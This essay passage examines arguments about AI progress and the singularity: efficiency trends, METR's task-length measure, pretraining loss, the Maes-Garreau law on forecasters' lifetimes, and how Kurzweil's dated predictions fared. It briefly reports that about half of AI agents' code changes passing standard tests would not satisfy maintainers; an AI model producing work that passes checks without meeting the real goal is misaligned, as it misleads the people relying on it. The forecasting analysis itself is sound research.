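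Measurements that hold the hardware fixed show that AI training has become more efficient. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on the same machines. The time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes, through 82 documented improvements, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is a 33-fold gain in roughly two years, far faster than Moore's law. The Dwarkesh Podcast, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of data and model design by training small models with the published recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

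Lanier was therefore wrong to expect software in general to stand still, at least where engineers have a clear target to optimise. His point about brittleness has held up better. In March 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Notes* that about half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed a standard set of tests would still not have satisfied the projects' maintainers.

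In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that the science would be too slow, because the software for a singularity requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They described a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories the further they go into a natural system. Breakthroughs in brain science arrive irregularly, and nothing makes them double at regular intervals.

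According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen argues that three routes to human-level AI are all too slow to reach it by 2045. Researchers could understand the brain, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. He argues that copying also requires understanding, because even a perfect scan is useless to somebody who doesn't know how the parts behave. AI Impacts objected that Allen gave no rates of progress. A purely qualitative argument can't show whether slow progress will reach a distant goal by a given year.

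Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each holding two bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and he estimated that it would compress to about 50 million bytes, of which perhaps half concerns the brain. A brain contains far more detail than that, so most of the detail must come from repeated patterns and learning.

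The biologist PZ Myers attacked an earlier version of this calculation in 2010. He argued that the genome is not a blueprint, because its instructions work only through proteins, cells and a long process of development, and its length measures none of these. This is a strong objection to the idea that the brain's design can be read from DNA. Kurzweil said he meant only to put a limit on the design's complexity. But a short description can still be extremely hard to find, so the limit is little help in predicting how long the science will take.

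Engineers have since made a lot of progress on the third route without the understanding that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, described modern AI as mostly the result of training one predictor on a very large body of data. He called the process simple and hard to interpret, and the resulting abilities hard to predict. The complexity brake may well hold for neuroscience, but it no longer looks like a good reason to expect slow progress in AI. Kurzweil's idea of a compact design that learns the rest also fits language models fairly well, since the program that trains one is tiny compared with the billions of numbers it produces. He had, however, expected the design to come from the brain.

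### Whether any measure of AI's output grows exponentially

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly wrote that he could find exponential growth only in AI's inputs, the resources that go into making it. He asked experts for a measure of intelligence that doubled at regular intervals, and they agreed that there wasn't one. Kurzweil told him that each further level of ability takes exponentially more computation and more complex algorithms. Exponential inputs would then produce linear gains in output, which Kelly considered almost the opposite of an explosion.

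A measure that does double now exists. METR times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. To cover a wide enough range, it combined three sets of tests, from jobs of a few seconds to problems that occupy an expert for eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these results:

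| Model | Release | Length of task for a person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

In all, the length doubled more than ten times in a little over three years. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, but its update found a doubling about every three and a half months for models from 2024 onwards, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*. Anthropic's Mythos had reached about 16 hours by May 2026.

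Kelly's remark therefore no longer holds for every output measure, but he may still have been right about intelligence. There is no evidence that a two-hour task takes twice as much intelligence as a one-hour task. If each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, exponential growth in task length means linear growth in ability, as Kurzweil had told Kelly.

The figures are also rough. Lee reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work, and that task lengths are much shorter at 80 per cent. He added that software tasks are a small part of what people do in 16 hours. The test tasks are also self-contained and easy to check, unlike much office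 work.

Modis's argument about S-curves has reappeared here. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's data and found that its inflection point, where growth is fastest, had already passed. METR had put any such point far in the future. If the curve in hours had passed its inflection point, later gains should generally be smaller. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as their paper, raised the record set two months earlier by about six hours, a larger gain than any previous model's. The error margins are too wide for one model to refute the fit, but the result shows how little a sigmoid fitted to a rising curve can be trusted. Measured progress will also flatten once models can do nearly all the tests, whether or not their real ability keeps improving.

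### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss avoids the problem of tests that become too easy. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measured it on code from its own files that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-4 scored 0.91, or 40 per cent, and a model that scored about 0.76, or 47 per cent, began to solve open problems in mathematics.

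In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 published models for METR. Progress appears to have sped up rather than levelled off. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster.

The bend may partly reflect catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the online forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. OpenAI similarly credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, with automation playing a smaller part. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the 0.76 model of 2026, the loss fell by only about 0.04 a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz also relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the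 chart's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces during this period, and he was unsure whether the chart corrects for that.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes current models useful. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and pointed out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards for success. He compared loss with Anthropic's version of an index of test results, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but index scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137.

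AI could keep improving even if the line on this chart went flat. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI expects the curve to slow as it nears that limit, while each small reduction in loss brings a larger increase in intelligence. If so, the curve must eventually level off, as Modis would predict, but that would not show whether ability levels off too.

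Kaplan's index derives from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that compiles it, found that the best score rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. But the scale has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain at the bottom may not represent the same increase in ability as one at the top. Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the test. Of the four measures Epoch AI examined, one fitted a single straight line. That test gives models only five attempts at a program and no outside tools.

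Faster progress would matter most to the singularity argument if AI itself were causing it. In November 2026 METR reported on a study of Anthropic's internal data. Capabilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. stol.it's *KI macht sich selber besser* reported that METR thought AI might account for 80 per cent of the speed-up but called that number uncertain.

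The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggested a more ordinary cause for the speed-up in Anthropic's progress. OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit later. If a single change of method caused the jump, Anthropic's progress should continue in a straight line at its new, steeper slope, but if models are doing more and more of the research, the slope should rise again.

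## Whether forecasters date breakthroughs to fall within their own lifetimes

Some critics suspect that forecasters choose dates that suit themselves when they extrapolate trends. Kelly turned this suspicion into a hypothesis, the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people expect the technologies they hope for to arrive within their own lifetimes. If he is right, a predicted date such as 2045 may depend more on the forecaster's age than on the state of computing. The hypothesis is easier to test than most arguments about the singularity, because a test needs little more than a list of forecasts and the forecasters' birth dates.

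### From Maes's talk to Kelly's law

The idea began with Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. Some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers, known as uploading. In 1993 she gave a talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Linz. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, with whom she had worked, described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013). According to Brooks, Maes looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and found that each predicted date matched the year in which the forecaster would turn seventy.

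Nobody can check this because, according to Kelly's *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. Ars Electronica's *Festival-Program 1993* (1993) lists her under a different title, and there Maes's *Building Artificial Creatures* (1993) announced a talk about artificial animals. She may have given two talks, or covered both subjects in one. Either way, the perfect match depends on what one listener, Brooks, remembered about a decade later, and he didn't mention how many forecasters she had found.

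The journalist Joel Garreau noticed the same hope when he reported on believers in the singularity for his book *Radical Evolution*. He thought people also tend to expect other technologies within their own lifetimes once they can imagine them as achievable. Kelly named his hypothesis after both of them. He defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive, which he put at one year short of that person's life expectancy. His law reads: "Most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point."

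Kelly's law is a much weaker claim than what Maes reported. She found that predicted dates bunched at the end of the forecaster's life, while the law requires only that they fall before the forecaster dies. A 30-year-old who expects human-level AI next year fits the law, although her date has nothing to do with when she will die.

Kelly also offered two explanations. The first is that forecasters wish to survive. Those he described believed that the first superhuman AI would quickly learn to upload people, so they only had to stay alive until then. The second is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their deaths because change seems to speed up, so they date whatever they can imagine to the years before they die. This limit on imagination should affect forecasts of disasters as much as forecasts of cures, while the wish to survive should affect only forecasts of cures.

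### Kelly's evidence and what chance would give

With a researcher's help, Kelly collected all the forecasts of the singularity he could find, along with the forecasters' birth dates. Half of the forecasts placed the singularity within the forecaster's lifetime, assuming the forecaster lived to 100. Kelly thought Maes and Garreau's idea had some merit, but he acknowledged he had not looked at many other kinds of prediction.

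Half falls short of the "most" that the law claims, and a lifespan of 100 years is a generous assumption. The proponents' forecasts show how much the result depends on the assumed lifespan. Good, born in 1916, expected an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century, when he would be 84. Kurzweil, born in 1948, will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, the two years in his forecasts. All these dates fall within a lifespan of 100 years but outside one of 80. Vinge, born in 1944, gave a range from 2005 to 2030, when he would be 61 to 86, so whether his forecast fits the law with a lifespan of 80 depends on which part of the range one counts.

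A count of this kind also needs a baseline, because a group with no bias can easily produce Kelly's result. Suppose that forecasters' ages are spread evenly from 30 to 70, that they all expect to die at 80, and that their predicted dates fall evenly over the next 60 years regardless of age. They have between 10 and 50 years left, or 30 on average, so half of the forecasts (30 ÷ 60) will fall before the forecaster's death. If the same people expect to live to 100, the share rises to about 81 per cent. Some real forecasts look centuries ahead, which would lower these figures.

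Forecasts are less likely to fit Maes's version by chance. In the same example, only one forecast in six (10 years out of 60) would fall within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If half of a large sample did, chance would be a poor explanation.

Kelly also cited as evidence several large changes that seemed to be due around 2040, by which time most of the baby boomers would be dead. They included the singularity, a desktop computer with the power of a human brain, the peak of world population and China's economy overtaking America's. A wish for immortality doesn't explain this list very well, because demographers calculate the population peak from birth and death rates, and the peak wouldn't save anyone's life. A habit of placing big changes about a generation ahead would explain the list at least as well.

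### Age, date and selection

A fair test has to separate the forecaster's age from the year of the forecast. People who were 40 in 1965 and people who were 40 in 2025 could expect to live about as many more years, but they had very different evidence about computers. If the later forecasters in a sample also happen to be older, the influence of any news that makes AI seem closer will look like an effect of age. The opposite pattern can hide a real effect.

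People who think human-level AI is near have more reason to work on it and to publish a date than people who think it is 200 years away, so published forecasts will contain too many early dates. Early dates tend to fall within the forecaster's lifetime, whatever the forecaster hopes for. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* found signs of this selection. Researchers who worked on AGI typically expected it about two decades sooner than other AI researchers did. They may also have known more about it, so the gap doesn't prove a bias. Maes's sample was probably more selective still, since it consisted of people who had chosen to make public predictions about uploading.

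Finally, a lifetime effect is easy to confuse with a habit of always answering "in about twenty years". The table uses two forecasters, aged 30 and 70 in 2026, who both expect to die at 80. It gives the dates they would predict in 2026 and 2031 if they always said twenty years, and if they always chose the year they expect to die.

| Age in 2026 | Twenty-year habit, asked in 2026 | Same, asked in 2031 | Lifetime effect, asked in 2026 | Same, asked in 2031 |
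|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2046 | 2051 | 2076 | 2076 |
| 70 | 2046 | 2051 | 2036 | 2036 |

If forecasters habitually place the breakthrough a fixed number of years away, young and old forecasters would give the same date at any given time, and that date would recede as time passes. The correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be zero. If forecasters instead date the breakthrough to the end of their own expected lifetimes, two people born 40 years apart would give dates 40 years apart, and neither would change their date as they aged. The correlation would then be −1.

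If people live to 80, a 60-year-old who always predicts a breakthrough in twenty years will give the same date as a 60-year-old who predicts it for the end of their own life. Maes used seventy as the end of life, so in her test the two predictions coincide at age 50. If most of her forecasters were about 50, a habit of saying "twenty years" would have produced the match she found, even if none of them had considered their own deaths.

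In 2005, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, and he kept both dates in 2024. Had he been habitually placing breakthroughs a fixed number of years ahead, he would have moved both dates 19 years later. Keeping them is consistent with a tendency to date breakthroughs within his own lifetime, but also with a calculation about hardware that he thought was still on schedule.

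### The test by Armstrong and Sotala

The first proper test came five years after Kelly's essay. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, gathered from the literature by researchers at the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer in a survey of experts. Where a forecaster had dated only a less or more advanced kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

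For 55 of the predictions, the researchers could estimate when the forecaster would die. They subtracted that year from the predicted year of AI, so a prediction that fit the Maes-Garreau law perfectly would score zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 per cent, scored within five years of zero. The one-in-six rate from the chance example would give about nine, and luck could easily produce a difference of three.

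In a comment on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), a blog post about the same database, Sotala listed the individual scores of 37 forecasters, counting each person once and assuming a life of 80 years for anyone who had not already passed that age. The scores range from 41 years before the expected death to 184 years after it. Six lie within five years of zero, compared with seven from 16 to 6 years before death and four from 6 to 16 years after. The scores therefore show no peak at zero, which a lifetime effect of the kind Maes described should produce.

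Sotala also made a count like Kelly's. Of 65 forecasts, some by the same people, 31 placed AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 34 placed it later. Younger forecasters were more likely to expect it in their lifetimes, as would happen if forecasters chose dates without regard to age, since younger people have more years left.

There was more support for the other suspicion, that forecasters tend to put AI about two decades away. Just over a third of the forecasts put it between 16 and 25 years ahead, including 21 of 62 by people with relevant expertise and 13 of 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The usual explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. This motive is nearly the opposite of the one Kelly proposes, since it requires a date too late for anyone to hold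 the forecaster to it.

Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence of a preference among experts. They were more troubled that experts and non-experts had produced almost the same pattern, which suggests that expertise added little. This may be because people get better at predicting when they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody had yet seen a human-level AI arrive. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh repeated in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) that predicted dates for AI showed no sign of converging.

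### Later tests

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* used a later version of the same data and a simpler method. It found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the predicted time until AI. Older forecasters tended to expect AI sooner, as the law predicts, but age accounts for only about 0.03 per cent of the variation in predicted times (the square of the correlation).

The figure combines forecasts from six decades, so a change in fashion could mask an effect of age. Before the 1990s, for instance, nobody in the database gave a date more than fifty years ahead, but some later forecasters did. If the later forecasters were older on average, their longer forecasts would offset any tendency of older people to give earlier dates. A few extreme forecasts, like the one that scored 184, can also distort a correlation.

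Surveys avoid much of this trouble. Researchers choose whom to ask instead of waiting for enthusiasts to come forward, and everyone answers at about the same time. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when they expected machines to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. Most answered in the autumn of 2019. The analysis covered 289 respondents and used years since their first degree as a stand-in for age. Those with older degrees gave slightly earlier dates, but the difference was smaller than its standard error.

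AI Impacts had suggested a more general test of wishful thinking, which was to check whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. Zhang and colleagues' survey also asked how good or bad AI's long-run effects would be, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each one-point increase in optimism was associated with a predicted wait about 3 per cent shorter, with a margin of error from 24 per cent shorter to 24 per cent longer. The survey therefore found no evidence that optimism leads to earlier forecasts, though it could have missed a modest effect.

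A larger survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), also found no significant effect on the forecast, using time in the field as a rough guide to age. It surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, but this comparison covered only about 200 of them. Most authors at AI conferences are also far from the end of their lives, so neither survey is a strong test of how people forecast when they are close to death.

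The wording of the question mattered far more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year in which AI would have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and these researchers put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability for set years, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about every task, but 2116 when it was about every occupation, by which time nearly all the researchers will be dead. Forecasters who wanted AI to arrive within their own lifetimes would presumably want that whether the question was about tasks or occupations.

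These surveys are also hard to reconcile with a fixed horizon. In 2016 the combined forecast for AI that can do every task was 2061. Six years later it was 2060, but if researchers had kept naming a date 45 years away, it would have been 2067. Then, in little more than a year, it dropped to 2047. The researchers were only about a year older, so a lifetime effect can't explain that drop either. The obvious explanation is that they had seen ChatGPT and the other systems of 2023.

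Following the same people over time would separate the explanations best. Zhang and colleagues did this for 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. The researchers' combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. A lifetime effect would have left the date unchanged, and a fixed horizon would have moved it three years later. Neither fits, but the group was so small that the whole change may be noise.

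Predicted dates have since moved closer again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found a consistent shift towards earlier arrival across expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, with the central estimates of several methods in the 2030s. Those estimates are roughly 4 to 13 years ahead, well short of the older cluster of predictions at 15 to 25 years.

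### Biased dates and wrong dates

Kelly's law describes where forecasters place their dates, so a forecaster could follow it and be exactly right. It doesn't imply that people systematically predict breakthroughs too early, although Kelly often gets credit for that claim. His essay even opens with an example of the opposite error. He wrote that Wikipedia came as a total surprise because everybody "knew" that unpaid volunteers could not produce a reliable encyclopedia.

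Forecasts could come too early for at least three reasons, and the evidence for each differs. Researchers have tested for a lifetime bias only in forecasts of human-level AI, and they found almost no support for it. AI Impacts pointed out that the Maes-Garreau law might still hold for uploading or the singularity, because these could save a forecaster from death and human-level AI by itself could not. That is reasonable, although the distinction matters little to anyone who believes, as Maes's colleagues did, that a superhuman AI would provide uploading almost at once. The law is therefore most likely to hold for the kind of forecast Maes studied, but her data are gone. Forecasts published up to 2012 give some support to the idea that forecasters habitually place breakthroughs a set number of years ahead, but later surveys of AI researchers don't fit that pattern.

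Forecasters could simply be over-optimistic, regardless of their age or career, and the evidence that they are is mixed. In Armstrong and Sotala's database, 15 forecasts of human-level AI had already failed, and they looked much like the ones still open. But until human-level AI arrives, only forecasts that were too early can be proven wrong, so the list of known failures necessarily leaves out any that were too late.

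Shorter-term forecasts have turned out both too early and too late. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, AI researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The LessWrong post *2025 in ai predictions* evaluated specific predictions about 2025 and found that they had mostly overestimated progress. The difference may again come from selection, since the researchers answered a survey, while many of the forecasters in the LessWrong post had volunteered their views.

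Even if a forecast matched the forecaster's lifetime exactly, it would not show why they chose that date. When Brooks published a set of dated predictions on his blog, he stopped at 1 January 2050. He explained that he would be 95 by then and probably too exhausted to keep arguing about whether he was right. He based the limit on his lifespan so that others could hold him to account, not because he hoped to be uploaded.

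A forecaster's motive does not make a date wrong. Even a date based only on a wish may turn out to be correct, though it gives other people no information about when AI will arrive. Most forecasters also offer some reasoning, which readers can judge separately. For forecasts by non-experts, Armstrong and Sotala recommended judging the reasoning without knowing who made the forecast. Kurzweil has been open about his hope of living to see the singularity, but the computing threshold behind his 2045 date would be just as doubtful if a 20-year-old had proposed it.

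## How dated predictions have turned out

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990, so readers can check his record. His 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, described the world he expected in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two of those years have passed. Admirers put his accuracy at 86 per cent, while the engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, put it at 7 per cent. The two figures cover different sets of predictions, but much of the gap comes from choices a scorer makes before marking any of them.

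### The predictions for 2009

The 86 per cent is Kurzweil's own figure. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. "Essentially correct" meant only a few years from coming true, and he thought it fair to count these predictions as correct because the book dated its predictions by decade. An earlier count had 108 items, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, so the number of predictions is also open to dispute.

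Other people gave Kurzweil lower marks. Stuart Armstrong, whose database of AI forecasts provided the first proper test of Kelly's law, had volunteers grade the predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that their verdicts were about evenly split between right and wrong, which Armstrong considered pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead. The journalist Alex Knapp also graded them for *Forbes* and judged most of them wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

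Credit for near misses explains little of this, because Kurzweil's score would still be 78 per cent without it. The wording of the predictions matters more, as three disputed ones show.

| Prediction for 2009 | A critic's verdict | Kurzweil's reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Most portable computers will not have keyboards" | False | True, because music players, cameras and phones are portable computers |
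| Computers are "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" | False | True, because people keep phones in their pockets and pin music players to their blouses |
| Telephones translate speech from one language to another | False | True, because such apps were popular by December 2009 |

Kurzweil has the better case on translation, at least if the prediction only required that the technology exist. His case on clothing is weak, because a phone in a shirt pocket is not embedded in the shirt. Whether the prediction about keyboards came true depends on which devices count. Kurzweil pointed out that his full sentence described machines that make phone calls, reach the web and give directions, but few of the cameras and music players of 2009 could do any of that.

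Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that whether people mark a vague prediction true or false depends on how charitable they are. A prediction that "X is Y" might mean that X is always Y, usually Y or Y at least once. Misunderstandings also tend to count against Kurzweil, since a misread prediction is more likely to be false than true.

A forecaster's score also depends on how the scorer divides the text. If a prediction makes three independent claims, each with a 70 per cent chance of being right, a scorer who marks them separately will give 70 per cent on average. One who requires all three to hold will mark only about 34 per cent of such predictions correct (0.7³). One reader who required every part to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10 to 20 per cent, whereas Armstrong's more lenient rule had given more than 50 per cent.

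Luu based his 7 per cent score for Kurzweil on a Wikipedia list of predictions, which the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had linked to in an article praising Kurzweil's 86 per cent. People who compile such lists probably choose striking predictions over safe ones, which would lower the score. By the same method, the physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10 per cent, so Kurzweil was about average in a group that did badly. Luu also found better forecasters, including the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100 per cent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions. But Luu picked these better forecasters from memory and warned that this could bias the comparison.

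In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist marked his own group's forecasts from the 1990s and found 66 per cent correct and 22 per cent essentially correct. The total of 88 per cent is almost the same as Kurzweil's, so Kurzweil is not unusually generous to himself. Forecasters who mark their own work seem to end up near this figure, which is a good reason to prefer outside scorers.

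### The predictions for 2019

Armstrong later organised a larger assessment of the 1999 book's predictions for 2019. He divided the text into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings on a five-point scale. In rounded figures, they judged 12 per cent of the predictions true, 12 per cent weakly true, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false, and could not decide on 10 per cent, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. At best, about a quarter of the predictions for 2019 came true, compared with about half of those for 2009.

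The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, all about virtual presence or simulated touch, and judged all five false. One read: "The all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing." The statement with the best average mark, that a human underclass would still be an issue, required no knowledge of technology to predict. Kurzweil's next best prediction, more impressive for 1999, was that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

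Some readers suspected that Kurzweil predicts the right events too early. If he is about a decade early on everything, his 1999 predictions for 2019 would come true around 2029. If he expects change to happen twice as fast as it does, they would come true around 2039. Armstrong thought it would be worth grading them again in both years. The same corrections would move human-level AI, which Kurzweil was already predicting in 1999 for 2029, to 2039 or 2059.

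### Biology, devices and computing

Kurzweil's method failed most clearly on life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that medicine would be "adding more than a year every year within ten years", so anyone who benefited would gain remaining life faster than they used it up. He started from a claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year annually. Luu put the annual rise at 0.3 years worldwide, 0.2 in the United States, and only 0.1 in groups that already lived longest. Much of the worldwide gain came from reducing causes of early death, which can't continue once those causes are rare.

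In the 15 years to 2016, Kurzweil postponed the date by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029, but he did not change his date for human-level AI. He expected fast progress because, he argued, medicine had become an information technology when scientists learned to read the genome. Sequencing quickly became much cheaper, but its price doesn't determine how soon a treatment works in patients.

Kurzweil's predictions about devices more often described things that engineers could build but that people did not want. In 2019 most teaching and meetings still took place in person, contrary to his predictions, although video calls had been practical for years. Both predictions seem to have come true in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools and offices. This shift shows that the technology had been ready and that Kurzweil had misjudged people's habits and preferences, but it is not evidence for the law of accelerating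 returns, because an epidemic caused it.

His forecasts about computing and AI were more accurate, though not uniformly. In a book from the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. He also foresaw that in the 1990s a worldwide network would give people access to human knowledge.

Kurzweil correctly predicted that computer hardware would improve, but he overestimated the pace. He expected roughly $6,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations per second in 2019. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this with a high-end iMac Pro, which cost more than $10,000 and performed about 11 trillion, some 1,800 times fewer. Graphics cards offered more arithmetic for the money, though not 1,800 times more. If computing power per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil assumed, making up a shortfall of that size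 would take about eleven years.

Luu blames Kurzweil's habit of extending a curve without studying what produces it. Around 2000, chips were improving unusually fast because manufacturers were racing to beat the industry's official schedule. Semiconductor engineers expected the speedup to end, and undergraduate courses taught why, but Kurzweil treated it as a law.

### Scoring newer forecasts

Forecasters have since found ways to avoid some of these arguments over marking. In one survey, people predicted at the start of 2025 how AI would score on named tests by the end of the year. Epoch AI and two other organisations analysed the results in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast was about right on the tests, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would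 care about AI. Such questions leave little room for generous marking, but they look only a year ahead.

Well-known predictions by public figures have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows eleven of the "loudest" public forecasts. Five had reached their dates by September 2026, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions is a small sample, and loud predictions are probably bolder than most, so the 20 per cent success rate can't be generalised to all AI forecasts.

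The investor Nathan Benaich ends his annual *State of AI Report* with predictions and marks them himself a year later. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, according to Jason Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). When a prediction had several conditions, Benaich required all of them to be met, which is stricter than Kurzweil's practice. But his newest list includes "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so nobody can mark it strictly.

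Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to fix a similar problem. It turns Anthropic's description of "powerful AI" into testable conditions and asks for intermediate predictions. This is good practice for long forecasts because intermediate predictions can show that a forecaster is on the wrong track before the final date.

### The movement towards 2029

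Most specialists once thought Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was far too early. It is now near the middle of the range of published forecasts, though the forecasts did not move toward it steadily.

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey, begun in 2012, in which the median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. In later surveys, AI researchers first gave dates about twenty years further off, then nearer ones. The table compares the surveys, but their definitions differ, so dates from different groups are not directly comparable.

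| Forecasters | When asked | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts (Müller and Bostrom) | From 2012 | High-level machine intelligence | 2040 |
| AI researchers (Grace and colleagues) | 2016 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| The same survey, repeated | 2022 | The same | 2060 |
| The same survey, repeated | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Participants in the one-year survey | 2025 | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
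| LEAP, a panel of experts and proven forecasters | Spring 2026 | AI outdoes top-tenth experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at up to five times the human cost | 2050 |

The shift was larger on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the expected wait for AGI, as the platform's questions define it, fell from about 50 years to about five. Counted from 2025, a five-year wait ends in about 2030, a year after Kurzweil's date. The LEAP panel's date of 2050 shows that the shift is far from universal. Some of the difference comes from who answers, since people who volunteer for AI forecasting surveys tend to expect fast progress.

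The AI Futures Project, a research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has moved its dates both earlier and later. The scenario had AI automating the work of programmers in 2027 and becoming superintelligent later that year. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. It put superintelligence at 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

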